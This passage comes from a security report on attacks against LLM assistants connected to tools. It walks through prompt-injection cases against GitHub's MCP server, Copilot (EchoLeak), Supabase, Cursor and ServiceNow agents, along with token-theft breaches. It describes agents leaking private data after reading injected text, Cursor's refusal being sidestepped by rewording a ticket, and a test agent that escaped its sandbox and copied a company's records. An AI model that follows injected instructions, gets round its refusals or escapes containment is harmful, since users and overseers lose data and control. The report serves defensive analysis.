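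Stored copies can undo this filtering. The July 2026 version is designed to let clients fetch a list once and reuse it, so each list now carries a label that controls whether shared intermediaries, such as proxies, may keep a copy. If Pellworth's server labelled the head of finance's list "public", a proxy could store it and send it to the trainee. A server that tailors its lists therefore has to label them "private".

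Filtering also leaves two gaps. A caller can still request a tool that is missing from their list, so the server has to check permission on every call. And because the filter is based on the employee's permissions, injected text in a ticket that the head of finance opens can make the assistant use any tool the head of finance may use.

### Configuration files and the credentials around them

An assistant's configuration files can reveal more than its tool list. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Configuration*, which repeats an ATLAS definition, says these files define the tools, the credentials for outside services, the system prompts and the settings that control behaviour. An attacker who copies Pellworth's file can read it without sending the assistant any messages that might be logged.

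ATLAS contained little about such files until the second half of 2025, when MITRE worked with Zenity to add techniques aimed at agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) dates the release to September. Zenity counts 14 additions from the collaboration, four of which concern discovery.

The broadest technique is discovering how an agent is configured. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* lists three ways to do this: opening the dashboard where staff configure the agent, reading the agent's files, and asking the agent what tools it has. A company that locks down the files but leaves the dashboard open to all staff has blocked only one of these methods.

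The other three entries divide up what there is to learn:

- **Tool definitions** are the actions an agent can take.
- **Embedded knowledge** is ATLAS's name for the data sources an agent can read. MITRE D3FEND's *Embedded Knowledge* mentions customer data, internal policies and even credentials, and notes that mapping them can point an attacker to valuable targets.
- **Activation triggers** are the keywords or events that set an agent to work, such as an incoming email or a new document. Pellworth's assistant waits for an employee to ask about a ticket. If it summarised each new ticket automatically, an attacker who knew this could submit one at night and have the model read it while nobody was watching.

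The same release added a maturity rating with three levels for techniques: shown to work in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, and used by an attacker in a real incident. An entry in the catalogue therefore does not by itself show that criminals use the technique.

The release also included two ways of collecting credentials. In one, the attacker reads them from the agent's configuration. The other exploits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's context. Companies load documents into these stores in bulk and accidentally include some that contain passwords. An attacker who can query the model may be able to retrieve those passwords.

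The entry for collecting credentials through an agent's tools is absent from this release and has a higher catalogue number, so MITRE probably added it later. The sources that MITRE D3FEND lists for it include note-taking programs on an employee's own computer, which a company's security team may never have reviewed.

These three routes need different controls. Moving credentials from the configuration file to a secret store protects against someone who copies the file, but not against someone who controls the running tool server, because the server must be able to fetch the credentials to work. A secret store also doesn't protect a password that an employee pasted into a memo. The company has to find that password and change it. Deleting the memo may not be enough, since the document store behind the assistant can hold its own copy. ATLAS recommends software that detects and redacts credentials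 in retrieved documents and tool results, which can catch some of what a search for old passwords misses.

At Pellworth the courier firm's key is in a database table, so a search of documents and mailboxes would not find it.

### Errors and outgoing connections

An attacker can also discover tools from error responses. MCP returns a protocol error when the request itself is faulty, for example when it calls a tool that does not exist. An attacker connected to a server can therefore try likely names to work out which tools it has, even if the server leaves them off its list. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, which slows this guessing.

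The second kind, a tool execution error, is meant to help the model correct its input and try again. The specification's example rejects a travel date, explains that the date must be in the future and gives today's date. Clients should pass these errors to the model, so an attacker who injects text can exploit them too. If the text in a Pellworth ticket leads the model to ask for a column that does not exist, a database error that names the real columns would help the next attempt succeed.

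Developers can't remove all the detail from error messages, because the model would repeat its mistakes. A reasonable compromise is for the error to explain what is wrong with the input but leave out table names, internal addresses and software versions. The full message can go to a log that the model does not read.

Attackers can learn other things from an assistant's outgoing connections. If the assistant reads text containing a web address that the attacker controls and opens that address, the attacker's server records the request. The attacker learns that something read the text, when it did so and from which network. The request also shows that the assistant can connect to an outside server. Rehberger's image trick on Bing Chat carried stolen data in the address, but he could have confirmed that the route worked with a request that carried no data. ATLAS advises companies to restrict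 network access when they run tools in isolated environments. If the assistant can connect only to approved destinations, the test request does not reach the attacker's server.

According to Model Context Protocol, the July 2026 version of MCP also puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so that a company's gateway can apply rules without opening the message body. Anyone who runs a proxy that can read these headers, or has access to its logs, can therefore see which tools people use and how often. Developers can have clients copy parameters into headers as well, but the specification warns against doing this with passwords, tokens or personal data.

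### Whether hiding the tool list helps

ATLAS treats an assistant's tool list as valuable to attackers. According to MITRE D3FEND, the list helps them identify the agents that offer "the greatest value or opportunity for attack". OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run themselves and connect to their messaging accounts. Its threat model, however, rates the risk from tool listing as low under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)* because "tools are generally documented". The project has no specific defence against tool listing, though it suggests considering controls on which tools are visible. It rates the extraction of data from a conversation as a medium risk, since that data is accessible within the session by design.

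Both views make sense, but for different attackers. Someone who has broken into a company with fifty assistants wants to know which one can read the payroll and send mail, and could find out quickly from their tool lists. Someone attacking OpenClaw can read about its standard tools on the project's website. Pellworth is closer to the first case because it has its own connectors, and nobody outside the company has a manual for them.

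Attackers have less need to discover what an assistant can reach when they already know the product. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), for example, targeted Google's assistant through calendar invitations. Brodt and colleagues' account of the attack includes control of smart-home devices and covert surveillance over Zoom, but no reconnaissance stage.

Only one of the 36 cases included reconnaissance, but most of them are studies in which researchers chose a well-known product and tried their attack on it until it worked. A criminal who wants to get into Pellworth can't rehearse on Pellworth's assistant. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often attackers would need reconnaissance against private integrations. Judging by the shop experiment, they could have the model do it for them.

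Keeping the tool list secret is a weak defence against injected text, because the model has to know about its tools to use them. The attacker may not need to see the list. In the shop experiment, the model read the table descriptions, chose an action and wrote the query in one pass, so the attack could have worked without the attacker knowing anything about the tables. Cohen and colleagues propose limiting message length and the number of model calls, and adding detectors for jailbreaks and self-copying text. None of these measures hides the application's context. Brodt and colleagues review defences stage by stage but go from jailbreaking to persistence without covering any against reconnaissance.

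Hiding the tool list helps more against someone who connects to a tool server directly. If the server requires a valid token before it returns anything, a stranger who finds it on the internet learns very little. This barely affects usability, because legitimate clients already have a token. It is also ordinary access control, which would be worth having even if the tool list were public.

Hiding the tool list of a private integration like Pellworth's may therefore slow an attacker down and lead to some failed calls, which give defenders a chance to notice. That is worth doing where it has no drawbacks, but it makes less sense to keep a risky tool just because outsiders haven't heard of it. Removing the tool, or reducing the permissions of the credential it uses, limits both what an attacker can learn and what they can do.

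A tool list can also make an integration look safer than it is. A reviewer who reads Pellworth's list might conclude that nobody can send mail through the integration, although the mail token permits it. An attacker will probably not discover this permission by asking the model about its tools, but can read the token's scope after getting hold of the token.

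## 2025: moving from one connected system to another through the model

An employee who reviewed Pellworth's tools one at a time would probably approve all of them. The ticket tools can read customers' messages and post replies but can't access invoices, while the database tool can read invoices but can't contact customers. Once the same model can use both, text injected into a ticket can make it send another customer's invoice to a stranger.

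The model links the ticket tool to the database tool by copying what one returns into a request to the other, in an order that depends on the text it has just read. The ticket tool's code never calls the database tool's code, so a reviewer could read both programs in full and find no connection.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison writes that such a path is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to get data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A company can complete it by adding a tool that looks harmless. For example, if an assistant already reads tickets and invoices, a new tool for opening web pages gives it a way to send that data out. Removing any one of the three parts breaks the path, and later design rules build on this.

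### Five demonstrations

Researchers published five attacks of this kind between May and November 2025. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on the official tool server for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. The security company Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which its researcher Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. General Analysis, another security firm, attacked the tool server of the database service Supabase, which replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on the code editor Cursor through the ticket tracker Jira. AppOmni tested the agents in ServiceNow, software that companies use to handle internal requests.

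| Case | Entry | Authority used | Boundary crossed | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub tool server (May) | Issue that anyone can file on a public project | User's own GitHub access | Private to public repository | Proposed change on the public project | Secret scanning, text cleaning, optional block on outsiders' text |
| EchoLeak (June) | Email from outside | Employee's access to mail, files and chats | Outside mail to internal data | Image address that the browser loads | Fix on Microsoft's side |
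| Supabase (mid-2025) | Customer's support ticket | Database login exempt from row-level rules | Ticket text to a table of tokens | Reply in the ticket thread | Read-only and single-project modes, advice to avoid live data |
| AgentFlayer (August) | Outside support request copied into Jira | Developer's access to their own files | Ticket system to developer's computer | Ticket comment or web request | Advice to users |
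| ServiceNow agents (November) | Ticket from a low-privileged user | Administrator who started the agent | Attacker's records to other users' records | Attacker's own ticket, or email | Clearer documentation |

In all five cases, the system holding the data accepted the authority of someone entitled to read it. None of these accounts reports a criminal using the attack.

### From a public issue to private repositories

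A GitHub repository stores one project's code and documents, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public one. Invariant Labs set up a test account with a public repository for a small Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers then put instructions for a model in an issue they filed on the public repository.

Acting as the owner, they asked Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub's tool server, to look at the game's open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, read the issue and used the same connection to open the private repositories. It put what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read the owner's salary, plan to move to South America and private project names.

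GitHub's permission checks worked correctly, since the owner is allowed to read private repositories and publish to a public one. But nothing checked whether data from the private repositories should go into the public one. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, which gives the user a chance to stop the attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow every call and stop watching, though it gives no figure.

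Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, because the server's code had no flaw. It proposed limiting the model to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. The rule would have stopped this attack, but it would also prevent programmers from using the assistant to compare two repositories in one session.

In August 2025, GitHub changed its server to scan the inputs of tool calls to public repositories and block any that contained a recognisable secret, such as an access key (GitHub, 2025). Users can usually override the block. The scanner looks for credentials, so it would not have blocked the salary in Invariant Labs' test.

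In December, GitHub (2025) added a default filter for invisible characters and hidden formatting. The same release let users enable single tools instead of whole groups, and introduced an optional lockdown mode, in which the server withholds from the assistant any issues and comments on public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. This addresses the entry point directly, but public projects accept issues partly to hear from strangers, and a maintainer who turns lockdown on can no longer have the assistant sort those reports.

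Lockdown mode later turned out to have its own permission flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) explains that when several people shared one server over the web, lockdown mode checked permissions with the credentials of whoever had connected first. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, a wrong result from this check could let an outsider's text reach the model. If the first person's token expired, the check failed for everyone until someone restarted the server.

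### ServiceNow agents that enlist other agents

ServiceNow's assistant, Now Assist, consists of several agents with different tools. When an agent cannot finish a task, a coordinating component searches the same team for one that can. By default, agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel join one team, and other agents can find them. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello writes that most administrators do not know the coordinating components exist.

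Costello put two of ServiceNow's standard agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and sorts them into categories. The other can read, create and update records in many tables. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's.

1. The ordinary user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy in the text of a second, confidential ticket.
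2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the first ticket.
3. The instructions called for changing a record, so the coordinator brought in the record-management agent.
4. That agent read the confidential ticket and pasted its text into the first one, using the administrator's permissions.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the result.

The access rule on the confidential ticket worked as designed. It would have refused the ordinary user, but the request came from an agent running with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. An administrator who checked only the sorting agent's own tools would have underestimated the risk, because the team setting let the agent indirectly use every tool its teammates had.

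In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign roles to the attacker's account, including administrator. Where the company had set up outgoing mail, he could also send record contents by email. AppOmni describes these tests only briefly.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello also called the result "expected behavior" under the default settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Slack had given PromptArmor a similar answer a year earlier, and both vendors described the permissions correctly.

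AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such agents, recommends requiring a person's approval before any tool changes a record or sends mail. It also recommends dividing agents into separate teams, each limited to one task. An agent that only sorts tickets could then still follow injected text, but it could not activate an agent that edits records. Companies also have to check a ServiceNow setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if one of them does.

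### Support tickets, a database and a developer's computer

The Supabase case is the closest to Pellworth's situation. Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that limit which rows each login may see. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes the three roles in the demonstration. A customer could create only their own ticket. A support employee could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. A developer's editor connected through the tool server with a service key that allowed any query on any table.

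Text from the customer, who had the fewest permissions, therefore reached the program with the most. When the developer asked the editor to list recent tickets, the model followed instructions in one of them. It read a table of access tokens and wrote the contents into the ticket thread, where the customer could see them. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that a single tool server supplied all three parts of the trifecta, so a company that connected nothing else would still have been vulnerable.

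Willison says the service key bypasses row-level security, while Supabase insists that MCP does not bypass it. Both are describing the same arrangement, in which the rules still applied to everyone they covered but did not cover that key. Supabase acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges.

Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions inside the results. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more likely to follow injected instructions, and concluded that they reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data. Read-only mode runs queries as a database user who cannot write, which would have blocked the reply in the ticket thread. The tokens would still have entered the model's context, and an editor with another way to send data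 out could have leaked them. In July 2026, Supabase recommended limiting the server to one project and read-only access, but a developer who leaves out the project setting still gives it access to every project in the organisation.

AgentFlayer started further from its target, with an email from outside the company. In many companies, an email to the support address becomes a ticket in a customer-service system such as Zendesk, which copies it into Jira. An outsider with no account can therefore add text to a ticket that a developer later asks Cursor for help with. Cato Networks (2025) had described a similar attack on Atlassian's tool server in June, in which instructions in an outsider's ticket were carried out with the permissions of the employee who handled it.

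Zenity Labs ran two tests on Cursor. In the first, Cursor refused an explicit request for keys, but when the researcher reworded the ticket, it found an access token in the repository and sent it out. The second test targeted dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the developer's computer. Cursor's protection for outside files was on, but it did not stop the model from reading them. The researcher had turned off automatic tool calls as a precaution, so Cursor prepared a web request that would have sent the credentials out and waited for approval.

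Cursor's team called this a known issue. It advised users to review each tool server, connect only those that read trusted content, and list sensitive files for the editor to ignore. Zenity Labs considers the ignore list a best-effort measure. The advice about trusted content is hard to follow with Jira, since the developer may not know which tickets began as outside emails.

EchoLeak involved the least movement between systems. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The model then put internal data into an image URL. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation made the model use internal data without the employee's consent. The attacker could get only what was in the model's context, though that included the chat history and any retrieved files.

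Microsoft's browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, the defence that had stopped Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat in 2023. It failed here because one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other servers on request. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

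### Searching 10,121 tool servers for paths

The five teams each studied one product. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) uses the Jira case to introduce "toxic flow analysis", which looks at how untrusted input, an agent's actions and sensitive data combine. Doing this by hand quickly becomes impractical as tools are added, because a server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs in which one tool might feed another. Five tools make 20 pairs, and 22 tools make 462.

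Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, automated the search with SCAN-MCP, a system that reads source code without contacting any running server. Their final set, collected between April and July 2025, contained 10,121 public tool servers offering 90,200 tools.

1. It finds the code behind each tool's name and extracts that code along with the local functions it calls.
2. A language model labels where outside input enters the tool and where the tool could do harm, for example by reading a file, sending a network request or running a command.
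3. For each ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or make it possible to run.
4. Ordinary software builds chains from these links. It keeps a chain only if it starts with untrusted input, ends in a potentially harmful action, passes data between at least two tools and has no more than four tools.
5. The model drafts a test and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. The result is a reported finding.
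6. For a sample of findings, a person runs the test in an isolated virtual machine. A finding counts as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurs.

In one confirmed chain, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks those on a list of dangerous commands, and another that writes files. The first tool checks the command it receives but not the contents of the file that the command runs, so a caller can write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. In a second chain, one browser tool opens an attacker's page, another clicks the page's upload button, and a third uploads a file from the user's computer. The vendor at first considered this report out of scope, then changed how it handled upload paths about two weeks later.

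SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings, of which 8,422 (31%) were chains of several tools. The findings are unconfirmed, and some may describe the same defect. To estimate how many were real, Zha and colleagues checked all 150 findings from a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language.

| Findings in the 100-server sample | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Within one tool | 130 | 105 |
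| Chains of several tools | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 150 | 124 |

The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each chain, none produced the harmful effect, which is good evidence that the combination caused it. Three existing scanners reported no chains on the same servers because they examined each tool separately. Some of the 26 unconfirmed findings may be real, since missing logins or storage services prevented a proper test.

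The system also misses chains. When the researchers removed its filters, it produced 519 reports instead of 150, and they confirmed eight more chains among them. The sample also provides little evidence about the largest servers. None of its 20 reported chains came from servers with 50 or more tools, although those servers accounted for nearly a third of all reported chains.

The analysts called the tools themselves, so their tests show what a sequence of calls can do, but not how often injected text would cause a model to make those calls. SCAN-MCP also traces chains only within a single server. Pellworth's assistant uses a separate tool server for each system, so SCAN-MCP could pass all four servers and miss the path from a ticket to the database and back.

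### Seven stages in 36 cases

The survey by Brodt and colleagues covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. It divides an attack into seven stages and marks which stages each case reached.

| Stage | What it means in the survey | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Model drops a restriction on what it will do | 33 |
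| Reconnaissance | Injected text has the model find out what is within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Text survives to affect later use | 17 |
| Command and control | Attacker keeps sending new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or systems | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

Brodt and colleagues mark lateral movement in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 since then. Their survey includes only two of the five attacks from 2025 described above. They mark lateral movement for one, AgentFlayer, but not for the other, EchoLeak.

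As of February 2026, the survey gives conflicting totals for attacks that reached four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 in the case-by-case table. The table lists seven from 2024 and 15 from 2025 and January 2026, so the introduction's figure apparently leaves out the 2024 attacks.

Even the correct total is weak evidence that criminals' attacks are becoming more complex. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and the survey selected prominent ones. One exception is a 2024 case in which someone talked an AI agent into transferring $47,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. The total also depends on how the stages are defined. An email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence, which helps bring EchoLeak up to four stages. "Privilege escalation" refers to whether the model will act, so a case can count as privilege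 escalation even if no account gained a permission.

### Leak within granted access, or lateral movement

Some programmers saw little new in these attacks. In the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter called losvedir wrote that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do whatever the credential allows. The commenter added that GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository, which the owner could have used.

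The objection is right about the permissions, and a token for the game's repository alone would have kept the private ones out of reach. But the person who filed the issue had no access to the private repositories and gained some through the owner's assistant. Still, "lateral movement" is the wrong name for most of what happened, because its stricter sense requires the attacker to enter another system or account, not just use the integration's own permissions.

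By that standard, the GitHub attack, EchoLeak and Costello's first ServiceNow test were leaks. In each, data crossed a boundary that mattered to its owner, but the attacker did not get into another account. The Supabase attack and AgentFlayer went further by exposing credentials that could open other systems, but the reports on them don't describe anyone using those credentials.

His role test comes closest to the stricter meaning. An attacker whose account gains the administrator role can log in and act without the assistant, and would keep the role even after the agents were fixed. Security specialists would usually call this privilege escalation, though, because the attacker gains power within the same system. None of the five demonstrations went as far as Tenable's 2024 attack on Copilot Studio, which used one stolen credential to get the next and entered an internal database.

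Four of the survey's 11 cases, including the shop experiment by Cohen and colleagues, do not meet the stricter test because Brodt and colleagues attribute them to permissions that the application already had. Three others, all demonstrations, meet it more convincingly: the mail worm Morris II; AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through shared repositories; and ZombieAgent, which copies itself through ChatGPT. In each, the attacker's text can reach another person's assistant, which lets the attacker use permissions that the first victim's assistant never had, without stealing a password.

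After a leak, a company needs to find out what the model read and where the data went. If the data included a credential, the company also has to replace the credential and check the system it opens.

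## August 2025 to late 2026: stolen integration tokens

All five demonstrations from 2025 depended on a model following instructions in a stranger's text, but criminals could also get in without involving the model. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens issued to an AI chat agent to copy customer records from many companies, then searched those records for credentials to other systems.

### Why a stolen token works without the model

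After the first approval, a service checks only the token, so an attacker who copies Pellworth's mail token can use the access it grants without needing the employee's login or any code sent to their phone.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that tokens held by outside applications survive a password change, the usual response to a suspicious login. These tokens often cover mail, files and calendars together, and companies rarely review them after the first approval. To end the access, somebody has to know that the token exists and revoke it.

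The attacker's requests also look normal, because they arrive under the name of an application the company approved and are for data that application usually reads. Defenders have to notice subtler signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusually large export. The logs may also be gone by the time anyone looks. On many Google Workspace subscriptions, logs of connected applications' activity go back only six months by default.

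A vendor that connects its product to customers' systems holds many companies' tokens in one place. An attacker who breaks into the vendor can use those tokens to enter the customers' systems without having to attack each customer separately.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer and sales records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's advisory on the theft, dates the attacks on Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

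1. The attacker presented Drift's OAuth tokens to customers' Salesforce systems, which accepted them.
2. The attacker counted the records in four categories: accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. This was reconnaissance, and it took one short query per category.
3. The attacker exported large volumes of data. One query asked for up to 10,000 support cases.
4. The attacker then searched the stolen copies for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data.

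The attacker also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce itself. Salesforce checked the tokens, which were valid, but it could not tell that somebody other than Drift was using them. Some of the requests came through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, which gave defenders one way to find those requests.

Google judged that the attacker's main purpose was to collect credentials. Support cases are a good place to find them because customers and staff paste in passwords and keys while trying to fix problems. Pellworth's tickets probably contain some too. The advisory describes the search but no case in which the attacker used a credential found this way, so it does not show how much further the attacker got. Google told reporters that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

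On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. These steps did not protect passwords that the attacker had already copied from support cases, so each customer had to search its own records for such credentials and replace them.

At first Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that had been connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Google revoked these tokens and told every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google still had tokens to revoke, which suggests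 that the action of 20 August had dealt mainly with Salesforce. A company with a list of everything it had connected to Drift could have cut off all those connections on the first day.

### From Context.ai to Vercel

An AI company's stolen token let an attacker into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen that product, Vercel was not a customer of the AI company.

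Context.ai had released an "AI Office Suite" in June 2025 that individuals could sign up for on their own. Its agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in other applications that the user connected. The attack moved through two companies in five steps.

1. Around February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer and took passwords and tokens. According to press reports that Trend Micro cites, the employee had downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox.
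2. In March, the attacker got into Context.ai's environment in Amazon's cloud and took OAuth tokens belonging to users of the Office Suite.
3. One of these users was a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used the token to get into that employee's Google Workspace account.
4. From there the attacker gained access to the employee's Vercel account and then to a Vercel environment.
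5. The attacker listed customers' environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it runs, and decrypted those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Such variables often include database passwords and access keys.

Context.ai had noticed the intrusion in March. Its *Security Update* (2026) explains that it hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one affected customer and shut down the cloud environment. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens as well. Shutting down the environment could not invalidate the stolen tokens, because a copied token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it with the service that accepts it.

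Step 3 depended on Vercel's Workspace configuration, which, according to Context.ai's *Security Update*, appears to have let an employee grant an outside application broad permissions. Context.ai has an obvious interest in pointing this out, but Vercel's own bulletin (2026) advises other Workspace administrators to check whether anyone at their company uses the application, which had hundreds of users across many organisations. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls the failure a "definition gap", since companies review the vendors they buy from and nobody at Vercel had bought the application.

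The attacker's move from step 3 to step 4 is the least documented part. A token's scope does not normally include control of the account, yet Vercel writes that the attacker took over the employee's account. Trend Micro notes that nobody has disclosed how the attacker then moved into internal systems. It suggests single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool as possible routes. Each would require a different fix, so a company learning from this case has to consider all three.

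The last step worked because Vercel's variables were readable by default. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which stopped anyone from reading it back later, but they had to do this for each one. Trend Micro writes in some places that the unmarked variables were not encrypted in storage, but it also quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that all of them were. Vercel's bulletin describes the unmarked variables as ones that "decrypt to plaintext". Encryption made little difference because the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt the variables.

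Vercel found that the theft affected a limited group of customers, and later added a few more accounts. It found no sign that the attacker had altered the software packages it publishes. It warned customers that deleting their projects was not enough to protect them, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The attack took about two months, not the 22 months implied by some early reports, which put its start in June 2024. Trend Micro made the same mistake and corrected it on 21 April, after Context.ai published its account. The shorter period helps companies check their own exposure because it fits within the six months of logs that Google keeps by default.

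Vercel disclosed the break-in on 19 April. One customer said publicly that OpenAI had warned them nine days earlier about a leaked key that existed only in Vercel. This single report doesn't show that Vercel knew of the attack by then, but it is a reason to treat an unexpected leak notice from a provider as a possible sign that someone else's system has been broken into.

Rauch also wrote that he strongly suspected the attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI", because they moved quickly and understood Vercel well. The bulletin mentions the speed but not AI. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary scripts are also fast and a skilled attacker can read documentation in advance.

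### Late 2026: AI on the attacker's side

By the autumn there was better evidence that attackers were using AI. Much of it concerns ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, the simulated attacks companies commission to find weaknesses. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application proves its identity with its secret. Anyone who holds the secret can request new tokens in the application's name, so revoking a single token does not shut them out.

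Agents working for the attackers then used the compromised applications inside the organisations that owned them. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) relays the report's finding that, from 28 October, someone at a single internet address signed in to several organisations with credentials that were still valid. In one case, the attackers took credentials and data from the victim's key vaults and storage accounts and used its AI services. The security company Todyl had described sign-ins from the same address a day before Microsoft did.

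The attackers got in through secrets that developers had left in public repositories and nobody had replaced, not through an LLM integration. People have searched public code for keys for many years, and AI agents made the search and the steps after it faster. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) takes a similar view of the tool in general. The groups it names used ARTEX to speed up reconnaissance, credential attacks and web exploitation that they were already doing. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) had described one of these groups, Storm-0940, using ARTEX in an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise that led to the abuse of application credentials in Microsoft 365.

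On 4 November, Arghire (2026) grouped three more companies together in the SecurityWeek article *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*. The three cases have less in common than the headline suggests, though it was reasonable that day.

**WorkOS** sells login software to other companies. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reported that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework to get into an internal sales tool. Four days later, its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) corrected this account, saying the intruder was a security researcher's agent that had escaped from its isolated environment during the researcher's benchmark tests with ARTEX. The researcher came forward, and an outside forensics firm matched the evidence to WorkOS's logs. The researcher also confirmed deleting the data.

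The agent did not need an AI product at WorkOS to get in, because the sales tool was open to the internet by mistake and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. The tool also did not limit the rate of requests, so the agent could copy records in bulk. The first access was on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

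**Northflank**, a hosting platform, told customers on 30 October to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their environment variables. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) recounts that users reported strangers using their stored AI keys. The attacker therefore took AI keys, but Northflank had not yet disclosed how the attacker got in, and nothing published at the time shows that it was through AI.

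**Trigger.dev**, which runs background tasks and AI agents for developers, disclosed on 1 November that an attacker had read some customers' environment variables. In a short notice, *Security Disclosure*, its technology chief, Allam (2026), mentions a blocked exploit but does not explain how the attacker got in or mention any use of AI.

Such cases are linked partly by what the attackers stole. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, lists at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October. It describes a series of attacks by AI agents that led to "LLMjacking", or running models on someone else's account. Northflank is on the list, and *Northflank* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company itself pointed to similar network addresses in Wiz's report. Wiz later added Trigger.dev, noting that the company had shared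 no technical details.

An attacker also stole keys from Railway, another platform on the list. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) state in *Incident Report* that the attacker chained several exploits, moved through Railway's systems and decrypted variables for at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The theft led to $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026). In 2026, attackers also targeted model gateways, which hold larger numbers of the same kind of key.

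### Airbyte, where an MCP server was part of the way in

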